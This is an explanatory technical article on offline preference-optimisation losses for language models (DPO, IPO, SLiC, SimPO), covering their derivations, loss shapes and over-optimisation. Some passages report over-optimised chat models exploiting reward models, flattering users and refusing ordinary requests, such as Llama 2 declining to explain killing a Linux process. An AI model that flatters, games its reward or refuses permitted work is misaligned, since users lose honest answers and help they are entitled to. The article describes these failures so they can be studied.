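# Offline preference optimisation losses for language models and how they over-optimise

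## What does it mean to train on preferences and to over-optimise?

Offline preference optimisation methods train a language model on stored judgements about which of two responses is better. The best known is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) are similar methods. Many developers use these methods, which are simple and need little compute. They share a weakness with the more complex reinforcement learning methods they were meant to replace. Past some point, further training keeps improving the number that the procedure optimises while the model's responses get worse.

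### Responses, fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response, π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the response. The model therefore defines a distribution over every possible response to x, called a "policy", a term borrowed from reinforcement learning. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −69.

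A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Asked for the capital of France, it may well carry on with the capital of Germany and the capital of Italy, an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). To correct this with supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. The model learns by imitation, so someone has to write the good responses first.

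Preference data became attractive because judging responses is often easier than writing them. In the standard procedure, the fine-tuned model generates two responses to the same prompt and a labeller picks the better one. The resulting preference pair consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. It does not include a score or the labeller's reason, so it does not show whether both responses were excellent or both were poor.

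### The older pipeline

The established way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which runs in three stages. Lambert reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe became the standard around the launch of ChatGPT, was trained with roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts with comparisons for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

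Supervised fine-tuning comes first. The developers then train a reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), as the score of a response. Labellers supplied choices and no scores, so this stage needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

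P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If two responses score 2 and 1, the formula gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because the formula depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and no finite gap gives 100%.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), which is larger when the rejected response has the higher score. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if the labeller chose the other.

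In the last stage the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards whatever scored well. The objective has two parts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's own responses. π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which training starts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy:

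KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], averaged over responses y drawn from π

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the policy favours responses that the reference model considered improbable.

To see what β does, suppose only two responses are possible and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Response A scores 1 and response B scores 0. A policy that chooses A 90% of the time raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, at a KL divergence of 0.37. With β at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.04, so the change is well worth making. With β at 2, the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, so it would be better to keep the reference probabilities.

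Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, so the policy should stay close to those responses. The penalty also preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximise the score can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

### Why drop the reward model?

The pipeline works, but developers have to train more than one large model, and the policy must generate text throughout the final stage, which is slow. Rafailov and colleagues also describe the procedure as often unstable. Their alternative uses the algebraic relationship between the best policy and the reward under the objective above, which the next section derives. This relationship lets the policy's own probabilities replace the score, so a developer can compute the loss directly from the preference pairs, much as in supervised fine-tuning.

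An offline loss uses a fixed set of comparisons that existed before training began, and the policy generates no new responses during training. The same loss can also be used online, where the current policy writes new responses for every batch, a judge picks a winner and a loser, and the loss is applied to that pair. Offline training takes less compute and is easier to repeat. Its drawback is that the stored responses resemble the policy's own output less and less as the policy changes.

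The preference data may not match the reference model even before training starts. The original DPO recipe draws both responses from the reference model, but its inventors expected practitioners to reuse public datasets. When the model that generated a dataset's responses was unavailable, they advised fine-tuning on the preferred responses first, to bring the reference model closer to the data.

### Over-optimisation

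Over-optimisation occurs when further training improves the training objective but lowers the true quality of the responses. Typically, both improve at first, and then quality starts to fall. Researchers cannot measure true quality directly, so they rely on human ratings, benchmarks not used in training, or ratings from a stronger model.

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on them and badly on fresh examples of the same task. Lambert attributes over-optimisation to the objective itself, which is only a proxy for what users want. The model gets better at what the objective rewards, on new prompts as well as old ones, but this is not the same as getting better at what users want. More data of the same kind is a good remedy for overfitting but does much less to correct a flawed objective.

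Lambert illustrates over-optimisation with an experiment that Anthropic researchers published in 2022. They split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, then used one model to train the policy and the other to check it. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. If anything, the test was lenient, because both reward models learned from the same kind of labels and it would miss any bias that all the labellers shared.

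In chat models, symptoms of over-optimisation include padding, flattery, stock phrases and needless refusals. Llama 2's chat model, released in 2023, became notorious for refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. Lambert cautions against blaming such cases on the training method alone, since system prompts and the developers' data guidelines also contributed.

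*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) sets out two common explanations for over-optimisation in the older pipeline. The first is that, during reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Some of them get undeservedly high scores, and the policy moves towards them. The second is that the reward is badly specified. For example, if labellers tended to choose longer answers, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores.

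Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC deteriorate in much the same pattern as those trained with RLHF, often before they have gone through the dataset once. This is puzzling because offline training resembles ordinary classification on a fixed dataset, with no separate reward model to exploit and no scoring of new responses. The early deterioration also counts against simple memorisation, which normally takes repeated exposure to the same examples.

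A bias towards length explains part of the over-optimisation, because the bias is in the preference pairs and remains without a reward model. The explanation from unfamiliar input is harder to apply. If nothing scores the responses outside the dataset, why should the policy move towards bad ones?

### Two meanings of "penalty shape"

Much of the research on this question concerns the shape of a penalty, and the phrase covers two separate design choices.

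The loss shape is the function that turns a preference pair's margin into a loss. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, where the implicit reward of a response is β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every margin starts at zero. DPO's loss shape is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, SLiC's is a hinge and IPO's is a square. The loss shape determines how hard training keeps pushing on a pair that the policy already ranks correctly.

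The divergence penalty is part of the objective from which the loss is derived. The pipeline above uses the KL divergence, but other divergences are possible, and a different one gives a different formula for the implicit reward. A developer can change the loss shape and the divergence independently.

The divergence penalty is also easy to overlook because the standard offline losses contain no separate KL term. The reference model appears only in the ratio inside the implicit reward, which is evaluated on the stored responses. It is a separate question whether this is enough to keep the policy near its starting point.

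### Where developers use offline losses

Offline losses are still common in openly documented models, usually as one training stage among several. *Jais 2* (2026) describes an Arabic-centred model trained with DPO on more than 200,000 preference pairs. The Japanese project behind *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) built separate DPO datasets for its two model sizes and ran DPO straight after supervised fine-tuning. In *Limite 1B* (2026), a short DPO run comes between distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, and reinforcement learning.

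*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, offers the clearest case for keeping such a stage. Further fine-tuning on responses from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, made the developers' reasoning model worse, but using DPO to train it to prefer those same responses over far weaker ones from Qwen3 0.6B improved it. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks after fine-tuning, 71.9 after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 when DPO was added between the two, though each figure comes from a single run.

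In the same report, the developers managed over-optimisation by tuning the size of the dataset by hand. They did so because scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data had no effect or lowered them, while scores on a mathematics benchmark were still rising. Safety did not always improve with general quality. In the 32-billion-parameter chat model, DPO raised the chat score from 42.2 to 69.7, while the safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. In the 7-billion-parameter model, safety barely changed.

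Quality can also fall along with the loss for reasons other than over-optimisation. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), a first DPO run converged but left the model less accurate than before. The model routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and the developers suspected the mechanisms that spread work evenly among them. With these mechanisms on, DPO changed the top choice of sub-network for 54% of tokens, compared with 5% with them off.

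Other developers have moved towards fresh data. The Swiss AI Initiative's report *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares offline and online DPO on its 8-billion-parameter model. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the fine-tuned model scored 80.2 before DPO, 80.0 after offline DPO and 86.1 after online DPO, so the released 8-billion-parameter model uses only online DPO. On the 70-billion-parameter model, online DPO alone produced short, brittle responses, so the team ran an offline stage first. NVIDIA applied DPO in repeated rounds on new model outputs to improve tool use in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025). The post-training outline of its successor, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), lists fine-tuning and two forms of reinforcement learning but no DPO stage.

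Lambert judges from the wider evidence that DPO and related methods perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning, and sees the newest recipes relying on reinforcement learning and on distillation from specialised teacher models. Offline losses are still used because they are simple and quick to iterate on. In most popular datasets, an AI model now picks the preferred response. For Apertus, 24 models wrote the responses and another model scored them. Such pairs are a proxy for human opinion even before a model is trained on them.

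## How can a loss replace the reward model?

DPO needs no separate reward model because the reinforcement learning objective has an exact solution, which relates each reward to the policy's own probabilities. The derivation finds this solution, solves it for the reward and substitutes the result into the reward model's loss.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt x and any reward r. The objective is to maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

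maximise E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

minimise E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the other logarithm:

minimise E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

The denominator is now the reference model's probability, scaled up for responses with high rewards. It is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing by its total, Z(x), fixes that:

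Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The log Z(x) term does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

In the earlier example with two responses, the reference model gave each a probability of 0.5, and A scored 1 while B scored 0. The formula gives A a probability of 0.62 when β is 2 and 0.99995 when β is 0.1.

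Earlier work had derived this formula, but it was hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens.

### From the policy back to the reward

The inventors of DPO used the formula in the opposite direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its optimal policy:

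r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

In the two-response example with β = 2, the first term is 0.44 for A and −0.56 for B, and the second term is 0.56 for both. Adding the terms gives the original scores, 1 for A and 0 for B.

Z(x) is still in the equation, but it has the same value for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so Z(x) cancels. Writing y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one:

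r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

The last step replaces the unknown π* with π_θ, the policy in training, where θ stands for its weights. Putting the difference into the reward model's usual loss, −log σ(score gap), gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))]

The expression inside σ is the margin, the difference between the two implicit rewards. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses.

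The implicit reward omits the term β log Z(x), so it differs from the original reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Within a prompt, every response's score shifts by the same amount, which changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy. The shift can differ between prompts, so a response with an implicit reward of 0.5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with 0.2 on another. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability, each reward function has exactly one equivalent of the form β log(π / π_ref). The substitution therefore excludes no pattern of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows.

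The substitution loses information when the dataset contains scores as well as choices. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, point out that it removes the reward along with Z(x), so only the order of the responses remains. A pair with scores of 9.0 and 8.9 then has the same loss as a pair with scores of 9 and 1. Nothing is lost with human choices, which come without scores, but many current datasets use a model that gives scores. Mao and colleagues keep the scores by training the difference between the two log-ratios to match the score gap, rescaled for each prompt.

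### The gradient and its weight

Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities, one from the policy and one from the reference model for each response. The reference model never changes, so Lambert recommends computing its log-probabilities once and storing them, which halves peak memory use.

Training follows the gradient of the loss:

∇L_DPO = −β E[σ(−margin) × (∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x))]

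A training step moves against this gradient, so the part in the inner brackets pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down. The factor σ(−margin) is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of each pair's push. Every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. At a margin of −2, where the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round, the weight is 0.88. At a margin of 2 it is 0.12, and at 5 it is 0.007. Training thus concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weight the model can degenerate.

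The weight never reaches zero, so a pair keeps pushing however well the policy already ranks it. Some other loss shapes behave differently here.

A small margin can also require a large change in the model's probabilities. With β at 0.1, the default in the original DPO code, a margin of 2 requires a log-ratio difference of 20. The ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's must therefore be about 485 million times what it was under the reference model. But the change per token can be modest. If the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected response's probability stays the same, each token's probability only has to rise by 22%.

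Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, in a setting where they knew the true reward. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the results were. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations and used the classifier's scores to form six preference pairs. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly.

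DPO and PPO share the same optimum, so this result is evidence that PPO fell short of it in these runs. It does not show that DPO has a better objective. The test also suited DPO, because the pairs came from the reference model and each opening had several pairs.

### When do both routes give the same policy?

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends the substitution beyond the logistic loss to a general family of losses, each defined by a function f that turns a score gap into a loss. One can find the reward function r that minimises the average of f(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) and then the best KL-penalised policy for r, or directly find the policy that minimises the average of f(margin). The paper's theorem is that a policy that globally minimises the second loss is the best KL-penalised policy for a reward function that globally minimises the first.

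Every reward function has an optimal policy, and that policy's implicit reward equals the original reward up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so the two losses take the same value for the reward function and its policy. When one loss is at its minimum, the other is too.

The theorem shows that both routes give the same answer whether or not human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but that answer may be wrong. If preferences do follow the model, the logistic loss recovers the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, given unlimited and sufficiently varied data.

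#### A minimum has to exist, and training has to reach it

*RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves a version of the equivalence for DPO, explicitly assuming that the reward model's loss has a minimum. Real datasets can easily violate this assumption. If the only label for a pair favours y_w, a wider score gap always lowers the logistic loss, so no finite gap minimises it.

In RLHF, developers stop training the reward model while its scores are still finite, and the reinforcement learning stage then weighs those scores against the KL penalty. DPO has no such intermediate stage. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues agree in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) that DPO and RLHF have the same minimiser when the loss is averaged over the whole population of possible comparisons. They add that on a finite dataset, DPO's minimiser need not stay close to the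 reference model.

Even where a minimum exists, training takes only small downhill steps and may not reach it. Tang and colleagues warn that the equivalence arguments depend heavily on global minimisation, which may not be achieved in practice.

#### The policy has to be able to express the optimum

The derivation lets the policy be any distribution over responses. But a real model has a fixed number of weights, and changing them to make one response more probable also changes the probabilities of other responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO therefore finds the closest approximation to the true reward among the implicit rewards that the policy can express, where closeness depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset.

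They construct a small example in which this goes wrong. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so raising the probability of A always lowers that of B. The policy starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and A usually wins.

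DPO fits these comparisons by increasing θ, which makes B less likely even though B is the best response. With β at 10, the probabilities become about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, and the average true reward falls from 2 to 1.97. More labels of the same kind would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited data from a correct Bradley-Terry model. A separate reward model could learn all three scores, and the reinforcement learning stage would then decrease θ.

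A language model is far more flexible than this, but it also has many more responses to represent. The example proves that the failure is possible, but not how serious it is at scale. A separate reward model isn't always better, either. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs one case with a restricted policy in which RLHF beats DPO and another in which DPO beats RLHF. In both, the reward model is more flexible than the policy.

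#### Does the reference model have to rank the pair correctly?

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two methods share an objective only if, in addition, the best RLHF policy gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response.

The condition looks unnecessary for the equivalence itself. Yang and colleagues' proof that it is needed shows that widening the margin beyond the RLHF optimum lowers the DPO loss. But that is true of any pair whose labels all favour the same response, whatever the reference model's ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, some labels favour the worse response, and these raise the loss when the margin is too wide. If the true score gap is 1, 73% of labels favour the better response, and the expected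 loss is lowest at a margin of exactly 1, regardless of how the reference model ranks the two responses. Yang and colleagues themselves note in an appendix that the algebraic substitution holds with or without the condition.

However, their underlying observation is correct and useful. The DPO loss measures improvement over the reference model, so it can fall while the rejected response remains more probable than the preferred one. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.2, and training moves them to 0.02 and 0.1. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626, but the rejected response is still five times as likely as the preferred one.

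Even the optimal policy can give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. With β at 0.1 and a score gap of 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's ratio of preferred to rejected probability by e^10, or about 22,000. If the reference model makes the rejected response more than 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one, the rejected response remains more likely under the optimal policy. Over 100 tokens, this takes an average log-probability difference of just over 0.1 per token. RLHF has the same optimum, so this limitation comes from the shared objective.

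#### The data have to cover the possible responses

The equivalence also depends on which responses the comparisons include. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that, when the stored responses come from the reference model, DPO needs "global coverage" to be sure of reaching the best policy. This means that, for some constant C, no policy makes any response more than C times as probable as the reference model does. RLHF needs such a bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, because it measures that divergence on the policy's own new responses and can therefore limit it.

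A language model usually gives every response at least a tiny probability, so some constant C exists, but it is enormous. The 100-token response in the earlier example, where each token has a probability of one half, has a total probability of about 10^−30 under the reference model. A policy that always gave this response would make it about 10^30 times more likely than the reference model does. No dataset could contain enough samples to cover such cases.

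*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that the DPO loss does not determine the probabilities of responses missing from the data. A policy can redistribute probability among these responses and still minimise the loss, as long as it keeps the optimal proportions among the responses that the data cover.

### Two policies with the same loss

A single preference pair shows the problem. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.1, which leaves 0.7 for all other responses. The table compares two policies that training might produce with β = 0.1.

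| | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rejected response | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0167 |
| All other responses | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.883 |
| Log-ratio difference | 0 | ln 3 = 1.10 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.640 |

Policy 1 makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as a developer would hope. Policy 2 halves the probability of the preferred response and cuts that of the rejected response to a sixth of its original value. Responses that nobody compared now have a total probability of 0.88.

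Both policies have the same loss because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Policy 2 gives both responses a third of their probability under policy 1, and this common factor cancels in the difference, as Z(x) did in the derivation. The weight in the gradient is also the same, at 0.47. In practice, both probabilities often fall, for reasons discussed in a later section.

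The original RLHF objective does distinguish the two policies. If the other responses keep the same probabilities relative to each other, the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.039 for policy 1 and 0.106 for policy 2. In RLHF, the difference would also show up in new responses sampled from the policy, and the reward model would score the responses that had gained probability.

More comparisons would also separate the two policies. Suppose the 0.7 belonged to a single third response, and a labeller judged that one worse than the preferred response too. The loss on this second pair would start at 0.693 before training, then fall to 0.669 under policy 1 or rise to 0.741 under policy 2. With only the first pair, nothing in the data for this prompt favours policy 1 over policy 2.

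## Which losses belong to the family, and how do their shapes differ?

Tang and colleagues describe a general family with one loss for every choice of the function f. Training minimises the average of f(m) over the preference pairs, where the margin m is β times h, and h is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's.

Predicting which of two responses a labeller preferred is a yes-or-no classification problem, so many candidates for f already exist in statistics. Training can't directly minimise the share of pairs that the margin ranks the wrong way round, because a small change in a margin almost never alters that share, so its gradient is almost always zero. Statisticians therefore use sloping curves in its place. DPO's curve comes from logistic regression, SLiC's from support vector machines and IPO's from least-squares regression. Tang and colleagues list three more that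 had no counterpart in preference training: the exponential loss, the truncated quadratic loss and the Savage loss. Every f has to slope downwards at m = 0, so that training starts by widening the margins.

### Six shapes

Training widens a pair's margin where the slope of f is negative, because a wider margin then lowers the loss, and narrows it where the slope is positive. The table gives the slopes at four margins. Every pair starts at m = 0, and m = −3 represents a pair that the implicit reward ranks badly wrong.

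| Loss | f(m) | Slope at −3 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 1 | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^−m) | −0.95 | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.05 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | −1 | −1 | jumps from −1 to 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | −8 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| Exponential | e^−m | −20.1 | −1 | −0.37 | −0.05 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | −8 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^m)² | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.11 | −0.004 |

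Comparisons along a row are more informative than comparisons down a column. The squared loss starts with a slope four times that of the logistic loss, but this does not make training four times as fast. Most developers use Adam or a related optimiser, which rescales gradients, so a constant factor has little effect, as Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RePO*. A pair's influence on training depends on the size of its gradient relative to those of the other pairs in the same run.

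### Past the target: fade, stop or pull back

Like the logistic loss, the exponential and Savage losses slope downwards at every margin, so widening the margin of a correctly ranked pair still lowers the loss, but the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. At m = 3, the logistic loss's gradient is about a tenth of its size at m = 0, and the exponential loss's is a twentieth.

The hinge and truncated quadratic losses reach zero at m = 1, which is a log-ratio difference of 10 when β is 0.1. The hinge's gradient with respect to m stays constant up to that point, while the truncated quadratic's shrinks to zero as m approaches it. A pair whose margin is above 1 has no direct effect on training. Updates for other pairs change the same weights, however, so its margin can fall below 1, and the pair then contributes to the gradient again.

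The squared loss pulls a pair back if it overshoots its target, which can happen when many similar pairs push in the same direction. At m = 3 the slope is +4, so training lowers the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, twice as strongly as it raised it at the start.

Whether pulling back is desirable depends on what a wide margin means. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026), a study of classifiers that rank positive examples above negative ones, compares five of these shapes (all but Savage). It proves that only the truncated quadratic has a push that shrinks in proportion to the remaining shortfall and is zero once the pair reaches the target. This is useful for a classifier because there is little reason to undo a correct ranking. A language model also has to stay near its reference model, and a very wide margin suggests that it has moved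 away. Unlike the truncated quadratic, the squared loss corrects this by pulling the margin back toward the target.

### Wrong labels and divided opinions

The left side of the curve, where the model misranks pairs, matters when labels are wrong or contradict each other. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), the logistic and hinge losses grow roughly linearly as a pair becomes more badly misranked, while the squared loss grows quadratically. At m = −3, a pair's gradient is about twice as large as at the start under the logistic loss, four times as large under the squared loss and 20 times as large under the exponential loss. A few mislabelled pairs could therefore dominate a batch under the exponential loss.

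The Savage loss has a very different shape. It is steepest at m = −0.69 and flattens on both sides, so at m = −3 its slope is only a third of its starting value. This protects the policy from wrong labels, but it also slows the correction of pairs that the policy really ranks badly. Tang and colleagues present all six losses as convex, meaning that the slope never decreases as m grows. The Savage loss is not convex below m = −0.69, so their general arguments about convex losses do not fully cover it.

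The shapes also differ in what they learn from divided opinions. Suppose several labellers judge the same two responses, and the policy is free to choose any margin for them. The best margin then depends on the share of labels that favour the more popular response:

| Loss | 51% agree | 73% agree | 99% agree | All agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Savage | 0.04 | 1.0 | 4.6 | no finite margin |
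| Exponential | 0.02 | 0.5 | 2.3 | no finite margin |
| Squared | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 1 or more |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

The margins in the first row are the Bradley-Terry score gaps. The squared loss also distinguishes a narrow majority from a wide one, but its margins never exceed 1. The hinge loss gives a bare majority and near-unanimity the same margin, so a model trained with it learns which response is better but not by how much. Most datasets have a single label for each pair, which puts every pair in the last column. The main argument for IPO is that the squared loss limits the margin, as the next section discusses.

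### One IPO loss, several notations

Papers disagree about how to write IPO's target, and the same setting can mean different things. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced the loss. Apart from a constant factor, it is:

L_IPO = E[(h − 1/(2τ))²]

The 2 in 1/(2τ) is there because the loss uses each comparison twice, once in each order. The target for h is 1/τ when the preferred response is listed first and 0 when the order is reversed. The average of the two squared errors is lowest halfway between the two targets, at 1/(2τ).

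Tang and colleagues write the loss as (βh − 1)², which is lowest at h = 1/β. This target equals the original one, 1/(2τ), when β = 2τ. Other papers, including *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), keep the original formula but rename τ as β, which gives a target of 1/(2β). An IPO run with "β = 0.1" therefore has a target of 10 in Tang and colleagues' notation and 5 in *SimPER*'s. These targets are log-ratios, so the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's differs between them by a factor of e^5, or about 148.

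Comparing losses at the same τ can also be misleading. Calandriello and colleagues use τ throughout, so IPO's target log-ratio difference is 1/(2τ), while SLiC's hinge loss keeps increasing the difference until it reaches 1/τ, twice IPO's target.

The target is the same for all pairs in every notation. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that a shared target pushes too hard on pairs whose responses are nearly equal in quality and too little on pairs with a large gap. This objection holds for data with one label per pair, but when pairs have repeated labels, disagreement between the labels lowers the best margin, as the table shows.

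Like DPO's loss, IPO's measures improvement over the reference model, not the final ranking, and its fixed target for that improvement makes a wrong ranking harder to correct. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the IPO loss can be zero while the rejected response is still more probable than the preferred one. With τ at 0.1, this happens whenever the reference model made the rejected response more than 148 times as probable as the preferred one. On the same pair, DPO's logistic loss would keep widening the margin and, given enough training, could reverse the ranking.

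### Relatives that change the score

All six losses apply f to a difference between implicit rewards. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) describes a broader pattern, where f applies to the difference between any two scores, s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l). Several well-known methods keep a familiar shape for f but change the score. Most of them drop the reference model, so something else has to keep the policy near its starting point.

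#### SLiC as first published

The hinge in the table is a later version of SLiC. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used plain log-probabilities:

L_SLiC-HF = max(0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)) − λ log π(y_t | x)

In their experiments δ was 1, so a pair stopped affecting training once the preferred response was e times (about 2.7 times) as probable as the rejected one. A pair that the fine-tuned model already ranked this clearly had no effect from the first step. In the version with the reference model, every pair starts at a margin of zero and, with β at 0.1, affects training until the ratio of preferred to rejected probability has grown 22,000-fold.

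The last term, which replaces the reference penalty, is an ordinary supervised loss on a target response y_t, taken either from the fine-tuning data or from the best of the model's own samples. Zhao and colleagues chose it because it doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory. They note that a KL penalty performed similarly in earlier work on SLiC.

Zhao and colleagues trained the model to summarise Reddit posts. The fine-tuned model's summaries averaged 24 words. Training directly on human comparisons raised the average to 41 words at the checkpoint they selected, and the length kept growing as the hinge loss fell. They suspected that the data caused this, since other models had written the responses being compared. Using log-probability as the score may also have contributed, since longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities and the model has to compensate whenever the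 preferred response is longer.

#### SimPO: an average in place of a sum

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove this length effect by dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens, |y|:

L_SimPO = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ)

If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 200-token response totals −200 and a 100-token response totals −100, but both average −1. The average is also closer than the total to what guides the model when it generates text. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

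The SimPO paper calls γ a target margin. It shifts the logistic curve to the right, so the slope is −0.5 when the score difference equals γ, as at the start of DPO. Training therefore continues to widen the gap beyond γ, whereas IPO's loss pulls the gap back if it exceeds the target. The paper recommends a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the score difference reaches γ when the geometric mean of the preferred response's token probabilities is 1.65 times that of the rejected response.

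The formula has no term to replace the reference penalty. Meng and colleagues instead rely on a low learning rate, a varied dataset and the tendency of large models to retain what they know. They report a low KL divergence in their runs, but this is evidence only about those settings, and the loss would not prevent a larger drift under others.

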